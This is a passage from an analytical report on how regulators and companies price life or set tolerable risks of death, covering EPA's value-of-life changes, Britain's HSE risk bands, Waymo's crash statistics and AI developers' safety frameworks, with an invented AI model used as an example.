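The office's figure of $5.5 million was the midpoint of a range of $1 million to $10 million, taken from two reviews of wage studies (EPA 2010). In 2006 dollars it came to $6.6 million, about 11% below the standard $7.4 million. The range could have supported many other figures, and the evidence gave no particular reason to choose the midpoint. The office had also skipped outside scientific review, which EPA gave as a reason when it later returned to $7.4 million for all its work.

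An 11% cut in the value of a life matters only for rules whose cost per death avoided lies between the old and new values. It would not have affected the soot limit or the school-bus belts. People objected more to the value being lowered than to the practical effect.

### Health benefits without a price

EPA's latest change is much larger. In January 2026 it issued a rule on emissions from combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity. EPA announced in the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still count tons of pollution, and would return to putting a dollar value on the effects once it was "confident enough in the modeling." An analysis of the stricter 2024 proposal had put those benefits at $27 million to $92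 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*.

EPA had not set the VSL at zero, although a commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that the value of a life had gone from about $11.7 million to zero for these pollutants. EPA's website still recommended the $7.4 million figure later that month. A spokesperson told Newsday that not putting a price on health effects "DOES NOT equal not considering" them, and EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, promised to keep considering lives saved. But the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits, as Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* points out. Leaving deaths out of a total that counts costs in dollars has the same effect on that total as valuing them at zero.

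EPA's main reason was uncertainty. It argued that single estimates had led the public to believe the effects were better understood than they were. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, and that the National Academies and other bodies had repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. Hubbell used to run the EPA group that produced these estimates, so he is partly defending his own work. But his strongest point holds no matter who makes it. The costs of the turbine rule are also uncertain, yet EPA discussed that uncertainty in six lines and still put a dollar figure on them.

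Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, described an older complaint from business groups in an item published by his firm, Bracewell (2026). When EPA regulated mercury or lead, most of the benefits it claimed often came from removing fine particles, which the same equipment also captured. This may be a reason to regulate particles directly, which could be cheaper, but it is not a reason to leave out the avoided deaths, since the equipment prevents them whichever pollutant the rule targets.

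The change is still in force, and its consequences have grown. EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026 and for power plants in September. In November, Hubbell and other researchers estimated in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* that these repeals, together with a further weakening of vehicle standards that EPA has proposed, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power-plant repeal alone, they valued the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings EPA had estimated. They could make that comparison only because they were willing to price the deaths themselves.

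In all three disputes, people were angry that lives would count for less. Few of them seem to have objected to putting a price on a life, and in 2026 many were demanding that the price be brought back.

### Whether life should have a price

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling object to the price. They argue that cost-benefit analysis presents moral choices as technical ones, and that the extra pay a worker accepts for a risky job cannot show what a factory owner may do to a child who breathes the factory's smoke without having agreed to it. They also think the method is biased in practice, because companies can usually list their costs in dollars, while many benefits of regulation are hard to count and are left out. They would rather have the law require the best protection that is technically and economically feasible, and leave the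 moral question to public debate.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews regulations, defends the practice in *Valuing Life* (2014) and elsewhere. He argues that ordinary people pay for many safety rules through higher prices or lower wages. If they would pay at most $60 to remove a small risk, a rule that removes it at a cost to them of $100 leaves them worse off. Sunstein also thinks that vivid dangers frighten people more than common ones, and that counting deaths helps correct for this.

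Sunstein's argument works best when the people a rule protects also pay for it. He acknowledges that if a factory's shareholders bear the cost, its neighbours gain from the rule even when it costs more than they could have afforded. The argument also implies using different values for different people and risks, which agencies refuse to do. Their single figure reflects a moral decision to treat people equally as much as an estimate of anyone's preferences.

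Viscusi's defence is more practical. He describes how, in the early 1980s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted to require labels on dangerous chemicals at work. Its officials considered life too sacred to price, so they counted only the "cost of death", mostly lost earnings. In effect they had priced life without admitting it, and at such a low figure that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits. The White House budget office rejected the rule. When Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL about ten times as high, the benefits exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved it.

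This is a good answer to people who think that refusing to name a figure protects life. It is a weaker answer to Ackerman and Heinzerling, who would have required the labels without calculating a figure. But their alternative involves a trade-off too, because somebody still has to decide which protections are too expensive to count as feasible. They are more persuasive about technique, because an agency can be open about its final figure without being open about the choices behind it. The Department of Transportation lowered the value of a life by more than a quarter when it dropped two studies as implausible, and hardly anyone outside the profession would have known.

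### Why agencies can publish a price

Agencies that price lives don't suffer for it in court as car companies have, partly because they have orders to do the calculation. Since the early 1980s presidents have required or encouraged agencies to compare costs with benefits, and Executive Order 12866 requires a formal analysis for any rule with an economic impact of $100 million or more. Agencies still have some discretion. Holmstead told NPR, in remarks that Bracewell reproduces, that courts require EPA to consider costs and benefits but have not told it how.

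Agencies also have little to fear from juries. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which sets out when people may sue the US government for injuries, bars punitive damages and protects officials' policy judgments. If Richard Grimshaw had sued NHTSA for failing to set a stricter fuel-tank standard, he would almost certainly have lost, whatever figures the agency had written down.

The savings also go to different people. When NHTSA declined to require seat belts on school buses, school districts and taxpayers saved money, and no official earned a bonus. A car company that leaves out a part keeps at least some of what it saves. An agency also usually decides how much to spend on reducing a danger that someone else created, whereas a company decides how much danger its own products will pose. These differences probably explain why $3 million per life looked responsible in NHTSA's analyses and callous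 in the car company's.

These explanations fit the cases, but no experiment described here tests them against each other. Researchers could do so by showing mock jurors the same calculation, attributed to a regulator, a charity or a manufacturer.

### Using the VSL for advanced AI

Whether or not an agency has already tried to apply the VSL to a rule on advanced AI, the price of a life would be the easy part. The agency would also need to know how many deaths the rule would prevent. One way around this is break-even analysis, which Sunstein recommends when benefits are hard to estimate. At $14.2 million per life, a rule that costs $1.42 billion a year has to avoid 100 expected deaths a year. If its purpose is to prevent an attack that would kill a million people, it must reduce the annual probability of that attack by

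100 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000

Officials could then ask whether such a large reduction is believable. They would have to say publicly what they considered plausible, though they would not need an exact probability. AI developers have mostly avoided making even rough judgments of this kind in public.

The VSL is not valid for the largest catastrophes. It is based on the choices of people who faced small risks, and the Department of Transportation warns that it no longer applies once the payment to reduce a risk becomes a substantial part of someone's income. A 1% chance of human extinction within a year gives everyone a 1-in-100 risk of death. At $14.2 million per life, each American should be willing to pay $142,000 to remove that risk, more than most of them earn in a year.

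## Britain's published limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work and used to license nuclear power stations. Since 1988 it has published limits on how much danger a person may face, whereas US agencies publish a price for a life. The limits now cover the yearly risk of death for a worker and for a member of the public, and how often an accident at an industrial site may kill 50 or more people.

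### The Sizewell B inquiry

HSE published its limits because Sir Frank Layfield had recommended it in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. He called for guidelines on the "tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power. He thought that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, and that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety.

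HSE responded with a paper in February 1988. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), describes the attitudes Layfield faced. Many experts believed that estimates of risk were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand. Others said openly that people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it in public would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother them. HSE replied that nuclear power already bothered many people. HSE doesn't name anyone who held the second view, but its account is a rare report of experts openly giving the public's reaction as a reason for silence.

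HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the work hazards the regulator deals with. HSE had published a draft for discussion in 1999, and public concern about mad cow disease and railway safety had since strengthened the case for openness. HSE says on its website that it still relies on the framework and has not changed it. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the related guidelines for its inspectors but did not intend to change the principles.

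### The three bands

HSE sorts risks into three bands. The figures are one person's risk of death in a year.

| Band | Worker | Member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity becomes safer or stops, whatever its benefits, except in unusual cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The employer reduces the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
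| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable improvement is available |

HSE chose these figures by looking at risks that people already ran. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE thought that members of the public, who have less choice, should face at most a tenth of that, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of dying from an electric shock at home, a risk that doesn't change how people behave.

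The limits look different as numbers of deaths. If everyone in a city of a million people faced the maximum risk for the public, the expected deaths each year would be

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

At the broadly acceptable level there would be one death a year. No real city would have close to 100, because the limit applies to the people most exposed to a particular plant, and most people live much further away. But a hostile newspaper could have done the same multiplication and reported that HSE was willing to tolerate 100 deaths a year.

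In the middle band, employers have to weigh safety against money. HSE's 1992 paper used £660,000, the Department of Transport's figure, as the minimum value of preventing an accidental death. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and would avoid one expected death. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it because it costs about three times its benefit. But an employer whose workers were close to the 1-in-1,000 limit might still have to install it. British law requires the spending unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE expects proportionately more spending as the risk rises. Feigenson suspected that American jurors expect much the same of companies.

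HSE wrote in 1992 that the courts had never defined the multiplier that makes a cost "grossly" disproportionate, and that neither the regulator nor industry had asked them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. So even this unusually open regulator left an important part of the trade-off to judgment.

HSE also acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. This probably made the limits easier to publish, since HSE could say what was intolerable without condemning any large industry as a whole.

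The government sometimes acts even when the risk of death is low. In the late 1990s gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

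### Tolerable and acceptable

HSE distinguished "tolerable", the word Layfield had used, from "acceptable". Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. HSE added in 2001 that a tolerable risk is not necessarily one that everybody would agree to take or have imposed on them.

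The distinction has legal force, even if the same number of people die whichever word the regulator uses. A factory that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 11,000 a year is within HSE's limit, but it is still breaking the law if it could cheaply reduce that risk. HSE also left Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks.

### The 50-death criterion

A plant that poses only a small risk to each of its neighbours could still kill hundreds of them at once. HSE observed that people take one such disaster more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, so it wanted a further limit for large accidents. In 2001 it proposed treating the risk of a single accident "causing the death of 50 people or more" as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

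This is a risk threshold, because it combines a number of deaths with a frequency. HSE did not say that 49 deaths were tolerable, or that a site must have no chance of an accident killing 50. At a site exactly on the limit, the chance of such an accident over 50 years of operation would be about 1%. The criterion applies separately to each major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex or a pipeline, so a country with 100 sites on the limit would have one such accident every 50 years on average.

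The criterion can be much stricter than the limit for individuals. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical works and each faces the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year. If all those deaths occurred in accidents that each killed 50 people, there would be one accident every 500 years, ten times as often as HSE would tolerate.

HSE based the criterion on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where industrial installations endangered people living nearby. Improvements made after HSE studied the site reduced the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries to about 1 in 5,000 a year. After Parliament discussed HSE's reports, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The criterion therefore comes from a political decision about one existing site, where further changes would presumably have been expensive.

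An advisory committee on dangerous substances set its limit at 500 deaths with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. By 2001 HSE was using 50 deaths with the same frequency. HSE cites Canvey Island as the basis for the newer figure but doesn't explain the reduction where it sets out the criterion. The committee had assumed that an accident that kills ten times as many people should be ten times as rare, so its limit for 50 deaths would have been 1 in 500 a year, which is ten times the frequency in HSE's limit.

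Under the committee's rule, the 2001 criterion implies a limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more of

1/5,000 × 50/1,000 = 1/100,000

a year. This is the same as the threshold that the developer of Heron, the invented AI model, set for itself. HSE warns, however, that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may be wrong even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it can't simply be transferred to AI.

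In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. It withdrew this figure in 1992 because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and each new station would need its own decision. It decided to limit the risk from each plant instead, though it recognised that there must be a maximum number of reactors the country could tolerate. The total risk can therefore grow as companies build more plants, much as it can when each AI developer counts only the risk that its own model adds.

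### How people received the figures

According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, only 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the first version by July of that year. The closest public scrutiny came at the inquiry into another proposed nuclear station, Hinkley Point C, where HSE gave evidence. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry, largely accepted HSE's paper as a clear and accurate account of the risks but wanted stricter limits.

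Barnes proposed limiting the risk of death for members of the public to 1 in 100,000 a year, instead of HSE's 1 in 10,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations and kept its own for industry in general. Barnes also suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE rejected this as a standard because a company could lower the average by counting more staff who don't work with radiation. Barnes disagreed with HSE about where to set the limits but did not object to stating them.

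Press coverage could be fairly calm too. The Independent headlined its report on the 1992 revision *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, using one of the most reassuring figures. The article also gave the higher limits and reported that a serious accident could eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people.

HSE received more than 150 responses to its 1999 draft and described most comments as favourable. No respondent identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. These responses are limited evidence of what the wider public thought, since people who respond to a regulator's consultation probably have a professional interest in safety. *Evaluation of Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (Rick, 2004), a study published by HSE, found that the final document met its objectives for most readers, though it served some groups better than others.

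The regulators were open about the trade-off. Smith's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* quotes a statement about the 2001 document that refers to the need to "trade-off benefits, risks and costs". This may have caused little anger because the language was dry. HSE also gave its limits for individuals as fractions, which sound less alarming than a number of deaths, and compared them with familiar dangers such as traffic.

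### What made publication possible

HSE had a good reason to publish its limits because it could point to Layfield's recommendation from the Sizewell B inquiry. An organisation that announces a tolerable risk of death unprompted invites people to ask what it is trying to excuse. Critics could then challenge the figures at the later Hinkley Point inquiry.

HSE's independence also helped. HSE made no money from nuclear power, and neither the industry nor the commission that oversaw HSE could tell it whether to license a particular plant. But HSE was not fully independent, because a government minister could give it directions and industry nominated some of the commission's members.

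British law probably made discussing an acceptable risk of death less dangerous for companies too. It requires employers to assess their risks and lets them consider the cost of precautions, so an employer who writes down a comparison of the two is doing roughly what the law expects. Ford's and General Motors' lawyers could not say that about their engineers' memos, although HSE's documents don't show how a British jury would have reacted to those memos.

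Finally, HSE was dealing with established industries that had kept records of failures. In one of its simplified examples, a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both happening in a given year is

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million

HSE admitted that engineers had to use judgment to fill many gaps in the data, and that human error and other factors that were hard to quantify might make a large release of radioactivity up to ten times as likely. It was especially cautious about software, which can contain hidden design faults and which nobody can test on every possible input. In 1992 it thought nobody could justifiably claim that a computer system would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so it insisted on a simpler backup that didn't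 rely on software.

HSE needed these data mainly to check whether a plant met the limits. It had based the limits on risks that people already tolerated in mines, on the roads and at Canvey Island. Choosing limits this way doesn't require the failure records that AI developers say they lack, though checking compliance does.

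## Driverless cars and comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars already have the kind of safety data that AI developers say they lack. Their operators know how many miles the cars drive and must report crashes to regulators, and police have counted road deaths for decades. In the United States, NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. A company or regulator could easily name the rate it would tolerate from driverless cars. Most instead describe how the cars compare, or should compare, with human drivers.

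### What "five times safer" implies

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In October 2025 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, cited company data that made its cars five times safer than human drivers, according to *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says*. That is the same as 80% fewer crashes. If driverless cars replaced every human driver in the country and cut deaths in the same proportion, the number of people dying each year would be

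36,640 × 0.20 = 7,328

or about 20 a day. A journalist could accurately write that such a fleet saved 29,312 lives a year, or that 7,328 people a year died in crashes involving it. The cars would not be to blame for all of those deaths, since some pedestrians would still step out too late for any driver to stop.

The calculation assumes that the cars are as safe in snow and on country roads as in sunny cities, and that they prevent deaths as effectively as injuries. It also assumes that people travel no further than they do now, which probably matters less. Waymo thinks total driving would have to grow by over 80% before its cars increased crashes overall. That figure is too low, because if the cars crash a fifth as often, people would have to drive five times as far.

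### Mawakana's remarks

Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* describes how, at the same event, TechCrunch's transportation editor asked Mawakana whether the public would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if self-driving cars reduced road deaths. "I think that society will," she replied. *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* reports that she also said Waymo didn't think in terms of "how many [incidents] are allowable". She said the company assumes that days when something goes wrong will come, and plans for them.

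The Daily Dot wrote that her remarks struck many people as "callous and out of touch". In Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, the firm's founder called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would present human death as an acceptable consequence of innovation. The firm may hope to represent people injured by robotaxis, so the founder's outrage is weak evidence of public opinion.

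Mawakana had predicted how other people would react to a death. She had not stated a limit or said that Waymo would accept a death. Her critics ignored the difference, much as readers mistake a severity cutoff for permission. But the episode doesn't seem to have hurt Waymo's business much. A year later, the company was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

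### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
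| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can affect a count that small. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

For injuries in general, the main uncertainty is how many injury crashes human drivers have. NHTSA estimates that nearly a third of these crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

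Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have been involved in crashes that killed about

271.3 / 100 × 1.10 ≈ 3 people

If Waymo's cars were exactly that dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths. So even for driverless cars, nobody can yet measure the death rate with much confidence.

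The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar but less dramatic result in an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities studied, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

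Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be of little use for judging today's cars. Waymo still pools data across software versions because separating it would leave too few crashes to analyse.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's consultation draft, *Automated vehicles* (June 2026), sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes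 people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The draft has ten principles, all describing behaviour or general aims. Cars should, for instance, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and respond to the emergency services. None includes a rate of collisions or deaths. The department had considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a car met the target, that collision figures would arrive only after it had authorised the car, and that police data were unreliable in some places. It also worried about setting too demanding a target.

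Most of these are reasons why a limit would be hard to check, not reasons against setting one. The department calls zero collisions "unrealistic", so it evidently expects some. It is also willing to publish a number for the roads as a whole, since the government's road safety strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. That target implies that 35% of them would remain, though ministers presumably find the reduction easier to announce.

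The standard the department chose is also hard to measure. Waymo has modelled how a sober driver watching the road would respond to a hazard, but nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Waymo's published comparisons are with all drivers. An 82% reduction is large enough that the cars might also meet the British standard, but it doesn't directly show that they would.

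### American regulators and the freeway ban

The United States had no comparable national standard in January 2025, when Mawakana said she hoped the incoming Trump administration would introduce one (Fortune's *Waymo co-CEO says U.S. could lead globally on autonomous driving* (2025)). NHTSA can investigate crashes and requires operators to report them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate in the state. Neither NHTSA's reporting order nor the DMV's action against Waymo in 2026 was based on an acceptable death rate.

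The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 the week before, and another apparently tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo said the latest incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The ban stays in place until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

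Waymo's good record is compatible with the ban. Its comparisons with human drivers cover surface streets but not freeways, where it has driven too little for a meaningful comparison. Even a good freeway average could hide a serious danger to one group, in this case road workers. The DMV didn't need to set a tolerable number of deaths to decide that cars should stop driving into places where people were working. But its decision gives little idea of how many deaths it would accept from cars without that fault.

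The European Union may be an exception. Its rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for judging a manufacturer's test results, and guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on "Safety Targets and Acceptance Criteria".

### The cost of waiting

A stricter standard usually keeps driverless cars off the road for longer, while human drivers continue to kill people. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known version of this argument in 2017, when it compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the study, early release prevented more harm. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the logic is easy to check.

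Suppose cars that are 10% safer than human drivers could replace every American driver today, and cars that are 80% safer will be ready in ten years either way. Releasing the first cars now would save 3,664 lives a year, or 36,640 by the time the better cars arrive, which is as many people as die on American roads in a year. But about 33,000 people a year would still die, now in crashes involving driverless cars, and nobody could identify the 3,664 who had been saved. An executive would probably find those figures very hard to defend in public.

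The case for early release is stronger if the cars improve by driving on real roads, because the safer version then arrives sooner, but it could fail if early deaths provoke a ban. In the example, the better cars save 29,312 lives a year, so a backlash that delayed them by 15 months would cancel everything early release gained in the first ten years. A company could accept RAND's reasoning and still sensibly wait until its cars were much more than 10% safer than human drivers.

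### Wanting more than human safety

Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. British evidence supports this view less strongly. Everyone who responded to a consultation on the standard by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. *Automated vehicles* also cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that cars safer than a careful and competent driver could win significantly more public support, even though safety was not a priority for many respondents.

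The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, where participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. So people seem to want driverless cars to be safer than the average human driver, but don't necessarily demand perfection. None of this research compared how people judge the same risk from a person and from a machine, so it can't show that they hold machines to a stricter standard.

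It is partly reasonable to demand more safety from driverless cars than from human drivers. A sober, attentive driver is already safer than average, so switching to a driverless car that is 10% safer than the average driver might increase her risk. Driverless cars can also share a fault. Three Waymo cars entered the same road closure near Burlingame, whereas when one person misreads a closure, the next driver may well get it right.

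### Where the comparison stops working

"Five times safer" is easier to say than "7,328 deaths a year" because it takes the existing deaths as given. Nobody decided that 36,640 Americans should die on the roads in 2025, and a company that improves on that figure can describe any reduction as lives saved. In Tetlock's terms, this makes the choice look like one between lives and lives, because the comparison leaves out the company's revenue. The speaker also doesn't have to pick a number, because the standard is how safely humans drive, and it rises if they become safer. In the October 2025 interview, Mawakana kept returning to safety and to the deaths that human drivers cause, but she ran into trouble when asked about a single death caused by a robotaxi.

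The comparison with human drivers depends on the car replacing a person who would have done the same driving and killed people at a known rate. Some other uses of AI allow a similar comparison. For example, a hospital can compare an AI system that reads scans with the radiologists who used to read them. There could also be a human baseline for the accident that Heron, the invented AI model, might cause, if Heron had taken over a task that people used to do.

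Heron's other danger, helping someone to kill 1,000 people, has no such baseline, because Heron would not be replacing a human attacker who already killed at a steady rate. Attacks on that scale are so rare that "80% fewer than without AI" would mean 80% fewer than almost none, and any help from Heron would make things worse. Its developer also couldn't measure the danger by counting incidents, as Waymo can, since at 1 in 10,000 a year it would expect to wait 10,000 years for the first attack. The developer could still estimate Heron's marginal risk, but it would then have to say how much added risk is acceptable, which car companies don't have to do when they compare their cars with human drivers.

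## Safety frameworks of AI developers and the governments that asked for them

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Koessler and colleagues report that a company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor. A company could therefore keep its promise without saying how probable any number of deaths may be.

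The governments at the summit likewise said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without suitable safeguards, but they didn't propose any thresholds. Stelling and colleagues later counted twelve companies that had published the framework they promised and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised to publish one.

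### What governments ask for

The main American guidance is also voluntary. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended that organisations define their "risk tolerances" for AI. As Koessler and colleagues point out, it gave little guidance on how to do this, so each organisation chooses its own level. A British government paper from the same year was equally general in recommending that AI developers set risk thresholds, although HSE, another British public body, had been publishing limits on the risk of death for 35 years.

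The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Under the code's final text of July 2025, signatories must divide each serious risk into tiers. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may not go ahead if they find that it isn't, but the code sets no maximum probability of death.

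California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The Act defines catastrophic risk partly by a number of deaths, but lets developers decide what probability of such an event is acceptable. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework set a limit of "no more than 1 in 100,000 a year", violations would be easier to identify, which the developer's lawyers would probably see as a drawback.

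### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took 65 criteria from a proposal that adapts the practices of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% if it didn't mention the matter, and a phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent.

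Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median overall score was 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

These scores combine several criteria. Most companies did moderately well at describing in words what they want to prevent, and Meta scored 75% for this. But no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored more than 10% on that criterion. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate, and for justifying departures from industry norms.

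The criteria are partly SaferAI's own, since Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also led the proposal behind them. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, so a company would get no credit for careful internal limits. Different weights would change the ranking but not the finding that no company states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

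If anything, the scores for risk tolerance are too high, because a company can earn credit for describing a catastrophe in detail without saying how much risk of it is unacceptable.

### The closest approaches to a limit

Some companies state how large a harm must be before their framework applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" in its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a much lower threshold.

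| Company | Harm it aims to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| xAI, 2025 | "More than one hundred deaths", or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
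| Meta, 2025 | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams |

The three entries with numbers are severity cutoffs. Heron's possible attack, which would kill 1,000 people, is above xAI's cutoff and OpenAI's newer one, but may be below OpenAI's older one. The accident that kills five people is below all three.

OpenAI's two cutoffs differ by a factor of at least 40, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more. The company uses both at once, so the difference doesn't show that it became more cautious between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI says that the older framework reflects its own approach and may define catastrophe differently from the law. It also says that it set the older cutoff high to keep attention on the worst risks, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms.

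Under the older framework, OpenAI releases a model with dangerous abilities only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges this by considering the model's abilities, how people could misuse them, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI therefore says that it accepts some risk and who makes that decision, but not how much risk it will accept.

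Two of the lower-scoring companies came closer to using probabilities. Stelling and colleagues found that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms on a scale from low to very high, and that NVIDIA multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. These methods could help a company rank its risks, but to set a limit, it would also have to name the highest score it would accept.

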